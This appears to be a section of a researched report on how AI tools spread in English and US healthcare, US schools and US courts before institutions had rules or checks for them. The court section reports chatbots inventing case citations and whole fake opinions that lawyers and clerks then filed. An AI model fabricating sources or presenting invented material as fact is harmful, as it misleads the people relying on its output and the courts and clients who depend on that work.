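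Stanciuc says that 27 scribes are in use in England and that the MHRA has not classified AI scribes as medical devices. The second claim is too broad, because the registry required Class I registration until July and tools that suggest diagnoses are still devices. The figure of 27 may also be too low. NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* (2026) listed 19 suppliers in January and 30 in October, so the 27 may be a count of listed suppliers. If so, it leaves out unlisted tools, which were the reason for the June 2025 letter. It is therefore unknown how many of the scribes in use the NHS rules cover.

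The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates risks to patients without assigning blame, opened an inquiry in August 2026. HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* reports that adoption is accelerating while people do not fully understand the safety implications, and that work on scribes has focused on efficiency. HSSIB also doubts that the routes for reporting AI incidents are good enough to reveal new risks. More than a year after the first guidance, the NHS knows that its staff use scribes but has no reliable way to see the harm, which is an example of observational lag.

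The investigation covers adult hospital care, so it will not deal directly with GP practices. It was under way on 10 September, according to HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (2026), and a report should follow in summer 2027. The government has proposed abolishing HSSIB and giving its functions to the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals. James Titcombe, who runs the charity Patient Safety Watch, reports that MPs from several parties objected. One argued that HSSIB is the only healthcare body whose investigations are independent of regulation and enforcement.

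### OpenEvidence

English doctors needed a microphone and usually a connection to patient records, so their hospital or practice was likely to become involved eventually. American doctors who use OpenEvidence need only a phone. The app answers medical questions by searching sources such as the *New England Journal of Medicine* and writing a reply from what it finds. Clinicians in the United States can use it free and without limit once the company has verified them. Because the hospital has nothing to buy, it never starts the purchasing process in which it would normally examine a product.

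For *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists* (2026), Bagla, Hanna and colleagues surveyed all 70 hospitalists at one large American teaching hospital in August and September 2025. These were the doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who looked after its inpatients. The hospital had not endorsed any AI tool for this work and did not block any.

Thirty-six of the 54 respondents used AI in clinical work. When asked which tool they used most, 28 named OpenEvidence and four named ChatGPT. Bagla and colleagues expected younger and less experienced staff to use AI more. They found no significant difference, but the sample was too small to rule out a difference.

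The tasks were central to medical judgement. Of the 36 users, 31 had used AI to list possible diagnoses and 31 to choose tests or treatments. Hospitals that officially introduce AI tend to start with imaging, warnings about sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and note-taking. Bagla and colleagues suggest that institutions want efficiency, while individual clinicians want help with uncertainty. If this holds elsewhere, a hospital that reviews only the AI it buys will miss some of the uses that matter most to patients.

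Most users said they rarely used AI, meaning up to 25% of the time. The question did not specify whether this was 25% of all patients or 25% of the cases where AI could be useful, so a doctor who consulted AI about every difficult diagnosis might have answered "rarely".

The two-thirds figure is also uncertain. Bagla and colleagues think it is probably too high, because people who don't use AI had less reason to answer. The true share was between 51% (36 of 70), if none of the 16 non-respondents used AI, and 74%, if all of them did. Even at the lower figure, about half of the hospitalists had adopted AI without a decision by the hospital. But this was a single academic hospital, and the researchers don't know why its staff settled on the same app. Colleagues may have recommended it, or the company's marketing to doctors may have worked.

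OpenEvidence said in July 2025 that more than 40% of American physicians used it daily. This is the company's own count, and a survey of one hospital can't confirm or refute it. Wolters Kluwer, which sells the competing medical reference UpToDate, published a survey in January 2026 in which about 40% of health workers and administrators knew of colleagues using unapproved AI. The finding is plausible, but the company sells approved tools to hospitals and benefits when unapproved ones look like a widespread problem.

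There was little evidence on accuracy relative to the number of users. Bagla and colleagues found published validation of OpenEvidence only for treatment suggestions in hypothetical primary-care cases. Such a test can show whether the answers are reasonable, but not whether patients recover faster or suffer fewer mistakes. Their own survey did not record whether the app's answers were correct or whether doctors followed them. They warn that clinicians may trust a product because it carries a medical label. An AI system can also change without notice, so a good result one year may not hold the next.

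Some hospitals have since officially adopted the app. Sutter Health, a Californian hospital network, announced in early 2026 that it would make OpenEvidence available within its electronic records system. A contract can give a hospital usage data and a say over privacy. It may also lead doctors to assume that someone has tested the app's answers, but the experience with predictive models suggests that this isn't always true.

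### Predictive models that hospitals bought

Hospitals were using predictive models before chatbots, for tasks such as estimating which inpatients are likely to deteriorate or which outpatients need follow-up. Hospitals usually acquire these models officially, so they know from the start that they are in use. But a model that works well in one hospital may work badly in another with different patients or record-keeping, so local testing is important.

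*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analysed a national hospital survey from 2023 and found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of these, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias. The 39% that reported no local accuracy test had chosen the product themselves. Among hospitals with models, 79% used some from the company that supplied their electronic records. Vendors drove this adoption, and a hospital may feel less need to test a feature that comes with a system it already trusts.

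Wealthier hospitals, and those that built their own models, were more likely to test the models they used. Patients at poorer hospitals were therefore more likely to encounter a model that nobody had tested on people like them.

Newer figures look better. The US health department's *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025) reports that 71% of hospitals used such models in 2024. Among them, 82% evaluated models for accuracy and 74% for bias. Hospitals may have improved this much in one year, but the rise could also reflect differences in how the two analyses counted an evaluation. Both analyses rely on hospitals' own reports, which don't show how thorough the evaluations were.

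Epic, the largest American supplier of hospital records systems, sold a sepsis prediction model to hundreds of hospitals. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested it on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. Its accuracy was well below what Epic had reported. Hospitals could have found this out much earlier by testing the model on their own patient records.

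When a hospital buys an AI tool, it knows the tool is in use, but that doesn't guarantee that anyone reviews it. The hospital in Bagla and colleagues' study would have struggled to test OpenEvidence because it had no contract with the company and no record of what staff asked. A hospital that leaves a purchased sepsis model untested can't give those reasons.

### US rules on decision-support software

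American law leaves much of this checking to hospitals and doctors. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not review it. The software has to meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as scans or heart traces.
- It works with medical information, for example patient records or published studies.
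- It gives recommendations to health professionals rather than to patients.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that he or she does not have to rely primarily on the software.

In 2022 the FDA interpreted these conditions strictly. It said that software offering one specific recommendation, instead of a list of options, would generally count as a device. The agency relaxed this position in January 2026, when it said it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

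The British and American rules both rely on a clinician to check the output, but their criteria differ. The MHRA looks mainly at what the manufacturer says the product is for. Under the American statute, it also matters whether the professional can see the reasons for a recommendation. The maker of an app that links its answers to medical journals can reasonably argue that it meets this condition, while the maker of a risk score with a secret formula has a weaker case. But the statute requires only that doctors be able to check the sources, and doctors often use such an app because they are short of time, so they may not check.

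## What happened in schools?

American students and teachers also started using AI before most schools had rules for it. RAND, a research organisation, has surveyed nationally representative samples of public schools since 2023. In autumn 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's release, 18% of teachers used AI in their teaching, according to *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools in K–12 Classrooms* (Diliberti, Schwartz and colleagues, 2024). Only 5% of school districts, the local bodies that run public schools, had a policy on students' use of it.

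eSchool News' *AI use is on the rise, but is guidance keeping pace?* (2026) reports that by spring 2025, 53% of English, maths and science teachers used AI, and 45% of principals said their school or district had a policy. RAND asked each group different questions, so each row of the table follows one group.

| RAND survey question | Autumn 2023 | Spring 2024 | Spring 2025 | December 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
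| **Use** | | | | |
| Teachers who used AI for teaching or planning | 18% | 25% | 53% | – |
| Principals who used AI in their job | – | 58% | – | – |
| Middle school students who used AI for homework | – | – | 30% | 46% |
| High school students who used AI for homework | – | – | 49% | 60% |
| **Guidance** | | | | |
| District leaders with a policy on student use | 5% | – | – | – |
| Principals who reported a policy or guidance | – | 18% | 45% | – |
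| Teachers who reported a policy on AI and academic integrity | – | – | 34% | – |
| Middle and high school students who said their school had a homework rule | – | – | – | about 33% |

The spring 2024 figures come from *Uneven Adoption of Artificial Intelligence Tools Among U.S. Teachers and Principals*, by Kaufman, Woo and colleagues. The homework figures come from RAND's youth survey, which Prothero (2026) describes in *Students Are Worried That AI Will Hurt Their Critical Thinking Skills*.

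Between spring 2024 and spring 2025, the share of teachers using AI rose by 28 percentage points, and the share of principals who reported a policy or guidance on it rose by 27. Schools were writing rules about as fast as teachers were adopting AI, but they had started late and were not catching up. The comparison is rough because it sets what teachers do against what principals report.

Progress on rules may have stalled since then. *AI Diffusion Gaps* (Campos and Singleton, 2026) reports a survey of 1,254 principals, conducted between December 2025 and February 2026, in which 58% said their school had no written policy on generative AI. At most 42% had one, slightly fewer than in RAND's survey the previous spring. The newer survey included private schools and asked specifically about written policies, so the lower figure isn't evidence of a decline, but it doesn't show rapid progress either.

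Most of the recent growth in use seems to come from students. *Higher-Income Parents Use AI More* (Diliberti, 2026) presents RAND's latest results, which show AI use rising fast among American teenagers from 2025 to 2026. Educators' use has held steady over the past year, according to *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (Langreo, 2026).

Estimates of how many teachers use AI depend heavily on the question. According to GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026), the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, put the figure for 2024–25 at 85%. That is far above RAND's 53%. RAND's early figures cover more than chatbots, because its 2023 definition of AI included Khan Academy, a website with practice exercises, and Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. Only 53% of the teachers RAND counted as AI users, or about 10% of all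 teachers, opened a chatbot at least once a week.

### Who brought AI into schools?

In 2023, 11% of teachers used AI tools because someone had provided or recommended them, and 8% looked for tools themselves. The first group probably includes many teachers whose districts had bought learning software with AI features, so teachers were not the only ones driving adoption at that point.

The economists Campos and Singleton asked principals to recall whether teachers at their school had used generative AI in June of each year. The share who said yes rose from 6% in 2022 to 90% in 2025. Most schools had no written policy and 76% had no contract for AI tutoring, so they conclude that AI spread from the bottom up.

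The 90% is a share of schools, and a school could count even if only a few of its teachers used AI. The first figure also suggests that the principals' memories were imperfect, because June 2022 was five months before ChatGPT came out. Some principals may have been thinking of older tools.

### Why districts were slow

School districts noticed AI use sooner than the Victorian child protection department did. District leaders knew that students and teachers were using chatbots, but many did not know what to write in a policy. Diliberti and colleagues interviewed 11 of these leaders in the winter of 2023–24. One wondered how to make a policy for "something that is sort of eternally redefining itself". Another struggled with the wording because the policy had to be general and still apply to many situations. All 11 complained of a lack of guidance on policy and training.

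Nine of the 11 leaders also spent more time helping teachers use AI than writing rules for students, mostly because they thought it could make teachers' jobs easier. In the survey of 231 districts, 47% had no policy on student use and no plans for one. Another 17% thought their existing acceptable-use policy was enough, as the Victorian department had.

Teacher training came sooner than policy. The share of districts that had trained teachers on AI rose from 23% in autumn 2023 to 48% a year later, according to *More Teachers Than Ever Before Are Trained on AI* (Banerji, 2025). But 13 of the 14 district leaders RAND interviewed about their training had made it voluntary. Voluntary training may mainly attract teachers who are already interested.

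In 2023–24, 13% of principals in the poorest schools reported any guidance on AI, compared with 25% in the richest. Kaufman and colleagues define the poorest schools as those where at least 75% of students qualify for free or cheaper lunches, and the richest as those where fewer than 25% do. Teachers in the poorest schools were less likely to use AI at all. But among teachers who planned lessons with it, a quarter in the poorest schools did so at least weekly, compared with 16% in the richest.

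### Policies that teachers never see

A principal may report a policy that teachers have never heard of or cannot apply. In February and March 2026, Gallup, a polling company, surveyed 2,069 public school teachers about ten tasks they might use AI for. Ash and Senseman report in *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* that 34% had no guidance on any of these tasks. Another 48% had only informal guidance, such as conversations or shared norms, and 18% had some formal guidance.

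Even the 18% figure overstates how much guidance teachers had, because a teacher with a written rule on worksheets may have none on grading. For each task, fewer than 10% of teachers had formal guidance. On grading and feedback, where an error can directly affect a student's marks, 58% had no guidance of any kind.

Principals' and teachers' answers differ partly because policies often don't cover how teachers themselves may use AI. A rule against cheating covers what students may hand in, but not whether a teacher may paste a student's essay into a chatbot to get comments on it. Policies can also be too general. An expert interviewed by Education Week (2026) said that state guidance tends to be broad and often addresses administrators' problems, so district leaders have to interpret it for their staff. A school technology coach told Education Week (2025) that some districts hesitate to be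 specific because they fear setting a precedent they would later have to revise.

Only 6% of teachers say their school's AI policy is clear, according to Constantin's (2026) article of the same title on Stanford University's annual AI Index. About half of schools have no AI policy, which makes the low figure less surprising.

When teachers do receive guidance, it often leaves the decision to them. Among those with guidance on using AI for grading, 54% said it neither encouraged nor discouraged this use. Formal guidance was more likely than informal guidance to encourage AI use. For making student materials, for example, 69% of teachers with formal guidance said it encouraged using AI, compared with 51% of those with informal guidance. Schools with formal rules may have thought harder about where AI helps, but they may also have approved what their teachers were already doing.

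Students face similar uncertainty. In December 2025, only a third of middle and high school students said their school had a rule on AI in homework. The others said there was no rule, they didn't know, or it depended on the teacher. A student can therefore use AI in the same way for two classes and be accused of cheating in only one.

### New York City's ban

New York City, the largest school district in the United States, initially blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks. Its education department imposed the block in January 2023, about five weeks after the chatbot's release, citing possible harm to learning and concerns about the safety and accuracy of the answers. Schools could still request access, for instance to teach students about AI.

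Like a company ban, the block could not cover phones or home computers, where students do much of their homework. It affected students who had a computer and a good connection at home less than those who relied on school equipment.

David Banks, the schools chancellor, reversed the ban in May 2023. In an essay for the education news site Chalkbeat, he defended the initial caution but wrote that it had overlooked AI's potential. He promised teachers resources and examples of successful use. Such support can be useful, but it doesn't limit schools' use of AI or give anyone the job of checking it.

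In March 2026, almost three years after the reversal, the city was debating a moratorium, according to Intelligibberish's *Students Say AI Hurts Their Critical Thinking* (2026). By then students had had more time to get used to AI, so the city had lost the advantage of an early ban.

### An ordinary chatbot or a tutor?

A field experiment in a Turkish high school suggests that it matters which AI product a school chooses, as well as whether it allows AI at all. Debates about bans overlook the choice of product because they treat AI as one thing. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published the experiment in the journal PNAS in 2025 as *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*.

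Nearly 1,000 students took part in four 90-minute maths sessions. In each session a teacher first reviewed a topic, then the students solved practice problems, and finally they took an exam on the same material without any help. The researchers assigned students at random to one of three conditions for the practice part:

- The control group had only notes and textbooks.
- A second group also had a chatbot that worked like ordinary ChatGPT and ran on the same underlying model, GPT-4.
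- A third group had a tutor, also based on GPT-4, with instructions to give hints and not to reveal the full answer. Its instructions also contained the correct solution to each problem and advice from teachers on common mistakes.

| Condition | Practice score, relative to control | Exam score, relative to control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

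Students with the ordinary chatbot did better during practice but worse after they lost access to it. Bastani and colleagues argue that the students used it as a crutch, often just asking for the answer. These students did not think they had learned less, so a school that relied on their opinions would have missed the problem. A teacher who looked only at the practice scores would have thought the chatbot was helping.

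The tutor avoided most of this harm, but students who used it did no better on the exam than those who used notes and textbooks. The experiment is therefore good evidence for safeguards but weaker evidence for giving students AI at all. A rule that simply allowed AI would have permitted both products, although one lowered exam scores and the other had no clear effect on them.

The two products differed in accuracy as well as in how readily they gave answers. The ordinary chatbot solved the problems correctly only about half the time, while the tutor had the solutions. Accuracy may therefore explain some of the difference in results. Newer models make far fewer mistakes in school maths, which would reduce this problem, but students would be at least as tempted to copy from a chatbot that is always right.

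The exam also came directly after practice, so it didn't measure how much students remembered months later. In the classroom, students used the tool they were given, but at home a student who dislikes a tutor's hints can open an ordinary chatbot instead. A school that offers a tutor as an approved alternative to ordinary chatbots may still have to set some work that students do without a computer.

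Campos and Singleton cite the Turkish experiment to illustrate the difference between having access to AI and integrating it into teaching. Most American students seem to have only access. In RAND's December 2025 survey, 61% of high school students used general chatbots, which were far more popular than AI tools made for tutoring. If the Turkish results apply to American students, the ordinary chatbot is an unsafe default, and most schools have no contract for an AI tutor to replace it.

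Teachers' use of AI can also affect learning, and rules that deal only with cheating would not cover it. In *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, Barshay (2026) describes an early randomised trial which suggests that students may learn less when their teachers use AI. Those in the AI-assisted classes reported lower motivation and rated the lessons as less interesting, enjoyable and important.

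### AI-writing detectors

Many schools tried to catch AI use with *detectors*, programs that estimate whether a person or an AI wrote a text. A school can adopt a detector quickly because it doesn't first have to agree on how students should use AI, but the detector's mistakes can lead a teacher to punish an honest student.

OpenAI released its own detector in January 2023 and withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy. In the company's tests, the detector identified 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. If students handed in 1,000 essays and AI had written 200 of them, a detector with these rates would flag 52 of the AI-written essays and 72 of the 800 human-written ones. More than half of the students it flagged would be innocent, and it would miss 148 AI-written essays.

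Detectors also wrongly flag some groups of students more often than others. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged about 61% of the essays. They made few mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. Many detectors flag predictable wording, and people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the detectors flagged far fewer of them, so a student could avoid a false accusation by using ChatGPT.

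These results are more than three years old, and newer detectors may be much better. But if 1,000 students each write 50 honest assignments a year, even a detector that wrongly flags only 1% of them will produce 500 false alarms. A teacher can treat an alarm as a reason to talk to the student, but it isn't proof. In RAND's December 2025 survey, 64% of high school students worried about being accused of using AI to cheat.

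Detecting AI use also doesn't show whether the student learned anything. A school psychology professor who studies AI argues in Fortune (2026) that schools should ask for evidence of learning as well as look for cheating. For example, a teacher can ask a student to explain an essay in person. This takes more time than running a detector, but it can also reveal that a student who wrote every word understood little of the essay.

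### State deadlines

Most states have left districts to decide whether to have an AI policy. By October 2025 nearly 30 states had issued guidance, but RAND's Christopher Doss said there was "nothing binding" about it, according to Route Fifty's *State leaders can shape responsible AI use in schools, report finds* (2025).

Ohio went further and required every district to adopt an AI policy by 1 July 2026, 43 months after the release of ChatGPT. The state's education department had to publish a model policy by the end of 2025, which left districts about six months to adopt or adapt it. Tennessee had already passed a law in 2024 directing school boards to adopt AI policies, although Route Fifty describes Ohio as reportedly the first state with such a requirement.

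With a deadline, districts can't wait for the technology to settle down, an option that had appealed to some of the leaders RAND interviewed. The model policy also provides a text to work from, which those leaders had complained nobody had given them. Route Fifty's article appeared nine months before Ohio's deadline, so it can't show how many districts met it. Two weeks after the deadline, most districts nationally were still "scrambling to update or create policies," according to Britten (2026), an overview of AI policy in American schools published in *Study*.

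Counting adopted policies would be a weak test of the Ohio law. A district can comply by approving the state's model text at a board meeting, and its teachers may still not know whether they can use AI for grading. A policymaker quoted in Briefly's *How K-12 schools are left on their own to develop AI policies* called policy and classroom practice "two very different things". A state could learn more by asking its own teachers Gallup's questions, which cover what guidance they have for particular tasks.

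Tennessee lawmakers have considered a bill that would require the state to offer a free course on AI in the classroom to teachers of grades 6 to 12. These teachers would have to complete approved training by 1 August 2027, or within two years of getting their licence. The requirement would reach teachers who skip voluntary sessions, but completing a course is not evidence that anyone later checks how they use AI.

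## What happened in the courts?

AI use is often easier to prove in a court filing than in a student essay, because a lawyer can look up a cited case and find that it doesn't exist. Opposing lawyers also benefit from finding each other's mistakes, so courts learned within months that lawyers were using chatbots. AI use in a judge's office can go unnoticed for much longer, because law clerks and interns help draft the orders and outsiders see only the finished version.

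### Mata v. Avianca

The first well-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, was a passenger's injury claim against an airline. The passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT for research because, they said, their database subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. Their brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When Avianca's lawyers and the judge questioned the citations, the passenger's lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the supposed opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

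On 22 June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. According to Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such decisions, Castel found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, partly because they kept defending the citations instead of correcting them. He attached one of the fake opinions to his ruling (UNC Law Library, *Handling Hallucinations*, 2026).

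The ruling came less than seven months after ChatGPT's release, and Castel did not need a new rule to make it. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing vouches that existing law, or a reasonable case for changing it, supports the filing's arguments. Castel told the lawyers that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (quoted in Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

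However, an opponent catches only some mistakes. Hicks points out that AI can also produce arguments that subtly hurt the client, which the other side has no reason to mention. An opponent also can't see a lawyer paste a client's secrets into a chatbot. Opponents are a weaker check when both sides rely on AI. In June 2026, a federal judge in Mississippi punished four lawyers and cancelled a civil trial because both sides had cited fake cases, according to Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?*.

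### Standing orders, ethics guidance and sanctions

Individual judges also began issuing *standing orders*, instructions for everyone who appears before them. UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026) describes several kinds. Judge Dale Ho in New York asks lawyers to disclose their use of generative AI. A county court in Texas calls for a licensed lawyer to check anything AI contributed against a source that doesn't use AI. Many orders only remind lawyers of Rule 11. Some demand disclosure of any "use of AI", which is hard to obey because Lexis and Westlaw, the main legal databases, have used AI to rank search results for decades.

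In November 2023 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, proposed a rule for all its cases that would have required lawyers to certify either that they had not used AI or that a human had checked the result. Many lawyers objected that they were already responsible for the accuracy of their filings, and the court dropped the proposal in June 2024. *Mata* supports their objection, since Castel could punish the lawyers under an existing rule, Rule 11. But Rule 11 includes no warning that chatbots invent cases, which someone without a lawyer may not know.

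Courts and professional bodies mostly applied existing duties to the new tools. In July 2024, the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 applied the duties of competence, confidentiality and honesty towards the court to lawyers' use of AI. The Arkansas Supreme Court warned lawyers that typing confidential information into public chatbots might breach their existing obligations. In New York, an appeals court fined a defence lawyer $5,000 in the state's first appellate decision of this kind. The court held that lawyers who use AI must still check their citations, but it did not object to AI itself, as NYSBA's *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era* explains. Florida added the duty to check citations to its court rules in 2026.

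Sanctions are usually modest. In an article for the Maryland bar, Langham (2026) counted 58 cases with fines so far that year. The fine was between $1,000 and $5,000 in 26 of them and exceeded $50,000 in two. Courts also referred 21 matters to disciplinary authorities. A federal court in Alabama ordered one lawyer to pay opposing counsel more than $55,000 for the time spent on AI fabrications. It also recommended that the state bar find the lawyer incompetent to practise, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*.

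### Counting the cases

Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on *hallucinated* (AI-invented) material. It generally leaves out cases where one side only accused the other of doing so. People often quote its American or worldwide total without saying which, and this makes the trend look steeper or flatter than it is.

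| Date | Worldwide | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2025 | 206 | – |
| March 2026 | – | 808 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | – |
| July 2026 | over 1,700 | – |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 1,492 |

The first figure comes from MPR News (2025), the second from D.C. Bar's *Guardrails First* and the last two from Vaquill AI, a company that quotes the database. The 808 and 1,700 figures belong to different series, so comparing them would wrongly suggest that cases had doubled in four months. The American total was still below 1,500 in October, when it made up about 68% of all cases. Between May and October the database grew by about five cases a day, although some of the additions may be older decisions that Charlotin found late.

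The true number of affected filings must be higher, because the database can't include a fake citation that nobody noticed. Charlotin told NPR in 2025 that he suspected there were many more. Most of the cases involve people who represent themselves, according to Hicks.

### Why does the count keep rising?

The number of recorded cases depends on several things, which a simple formula can separate:

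N = F × a × e × d

Here F is the number of filings, and a is the share drafted with AI. The share of AI-drafted filings that contain invented material is e, and d is the share of those with invented material that a court notices and mentions in a decision. F or a rises if people use AI more, d rises if courts and opponents check more carefully, and e stays high if punishment doesn't deter people.

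There is good evidence that AI use in federal lawsuits has grown. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) studied more than 4.5 million federal civil cases. The share brought without a lawyer had long been about 11%, but it reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. They also ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 random federal complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit. It flagged 1.0% of complaints from 2023, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18.0% from early 2026, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution*. It flagged only one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, so false alarms probably account for little of the rise.

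*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) reached a similar result with a different method, measuring features of AI-written text in complaints filed by people without lawyers in two large categories of federal cases. Among complaints that did not use a court's standard form, 13.9% showed signs of AI drafting, after subtracting the share that looked that way before ChatGPT. This is an average over about three years, so it is consistent with the higher figure for early 2026.

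Invented citations in AI drafts may also have become more common again after an initial decline. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight versions of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. Early models invented about 25% of their citations. The best model from mid-2024 invented 1.23%, but GPT-5.1, from late 2025, invented 6.57%. Newer models also put more citations in each document and cited less famous cases, which take longer to verify. The experiment did not cover models from 2026, which may do better.

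These changes could explain much of the increase even if detection did not improve. AI drafting of federal complaints tripled between 2024 and 2025. Bloomberg Law's *More AI-Using Litigants Getting Caught Hallucinating* (2025) found a sevenfold rise in litigants whom courts caught misusing AI in 2025. In Canada, decisions that flagged fictitious cases rose from seven in 2024 to 80 in 2025, according to Law360 Canada. Both rises are steeper than the growth in AI drafting of complaints, but complaints are only one kind of filing, and later briefs usually cite more cases.

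Detection has probably improved too. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports that some federal judges' clerks now use AI to check the briefs lawyers file. After three years of publicity, judges are also more likely to suspect AI when they can't find a cited case.

It is unclear how well sanctions deter careless AI use. Several courts have said that lighter sanctions did not stop it, but the number of cases can rise even when sanctions have some effect. If AI use triples and the share of careless users falls by a third, the number of cases still doubles. Sanctions may be least effective on people without lawyers. Cohen-Sasson found that complaints with signs of AI drafting came disproportionately from first-time filers, who may never have heard of *Mata*.

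None of these studies separates use, detection and deterrence. To do that, researchers would have to check every citation in a random sample of filings from each year, including those no court had questioned. Automated checkers could help, but they still need human supervision. Liu and colleagues tested an AI agent based on GPT-5 that found 84.4% of the errors, but its overall score implies that only about 41% of its alarms were correct. False alarms would be an even bigger problem in ordinary filings, where errors are rarer than in the test.

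If filers don't check their citations, opponents, clerks and judges have to. People without lawyers often lack access to commercial databases, which makes it hard for them to verify citations themselves. Courts can enforce Rule 11, and someone other than the AI user often checks compliance. But nobody knows what share of AI-assisted filings is properly checked, so it is unclear whether oversight of filings has caught up with AI use.

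### What judges say about their own use

Jaitley and colleagues surveyed a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active federal judges, with bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges represented in proportion to their numbers. The survey ran from 2 to 19 December 2025, and 112 judges replied.

| Answer | Share of judges |
| --- | --- |
| Had used at least one AI tool in judicial work | 61.6% |
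| Used one weekly or daily | 22.4% |
| Permitted or encouraged staff to use AI | 33.3% |
| Discouraged it without a formal ban | 17.6% |
| Formally prohibited it | 20.4% |
| Had no official policy | 24.1% |
| Said the court administration had offered no AI training | 45.5% |
| Weren't sure whether it had offered any | 15.7% |

Legal research was the most common use of AI among the judges, at 30.0%. Only two said they used AI to make decisions. Westlaw's AI features were the most popular tools, ahead of ChatGPT, so vendors account for part of this adoption. One judge wanted AI on Lexis or Westlaw because "I can trust them to find real cases". That trust may be excessive. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study in which specialised legal tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, and recent entries in Charlotin's database link fabricated cases to products from the companies that own Lexis and Westlaw.

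The results are uncertain because 390 judges did not reply. Of the 112 who did, 69 (61.6%) had used AI. The share among all the judges surveyed could range from 14%, if none of the others had used it, to 91%, if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but it is unclear whether the survey figure is too high or too low. Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to reply, while some who use it may have preferred not to say so. The response rate varied from 33.7% among bankruptcy judges to 11.8% among appeals judges, only six of whom replied. Weighting the answers by type of judge raises the share only to about 63%, but this can't correct for differences between judges of the same type.

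The answers were also inconsistent. When asked later, 51% said they did not use AI in their work, including 15 judges who had already reported using one of the listed tools. Jaitley and colleagues suggest that these judges may have forgotten or used the tools very little. Some may also not think of a feature inside Westlaw as AI.

Judges know even less about their staff's use of AI. Several said they weren't sure whether their clerks used it, and Jaitley and colleagues think judges are more likely to underestimate this use than overestimate it. One judge learned about the risk from a clerk who had written a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. Ten of the 11 cases the tool cited were fake. If the clerk had relied on the tool instead, the judge would have been the first person in a position to notice the fake cases.

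### Two withdrawn orders

In the summer of 2025, two federal judges issued orders with serious errors, which the parties found. On 30 June, Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey issued an opinion in a securities case, and on 22 July the defence lawyers wrote to him about mistakes in it. On 20 July, Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi issued a temporary restraining order in a suit by a teachers' union. The defendants asked him to correct it, and he replaced it on 23 July. Between them, the orders misquoted state law, named people unconnected to the case and attributed invented quotations to defendants, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

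The parties could see the errors but not what had caused them. In August, Wingate described the mistakes in his order as "clerical". Both judges explained the role of AI only in October, after Senator Chuck Grassley, the committee's chairman, wrote to them. That was 112 days after Neals's order and 93 days after Wingate's. If the drafts had contained no obvious errors, people outside the two offices would probably never have learned that AI was involved.

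Neals (2025) explained in his letter that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research. Neals had banned this, but only verbally, and so had the intern's law school. The bans did not prevent this use of shadow AI. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant". Each judge said that someone had mistakenly published an early draft before the usual review. That mistake could have happened without AI, but publishing a draft does more damage when it contains invented quotations.

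Neals put his ban in writing. Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft independently, and his staff print each cited case from Westlaw and attach it to the final version. Wingate's remedy is probably stronger because it can catch a false citation even if a clerk conceals using AI. But it would not reveal that a clerk had let a chatbot choose which arguments to take seriously, as long as the cited cases were real.

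Some judges thought Neals had overreacted. Allison Goddard, a magistrate judge in California, told Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) that courts should embrace the technology. She has written rules for her staff, and warned that interns who learned to write with AI at law school may assume they can do the same in a judge's office.

### What the federal judiciary requires

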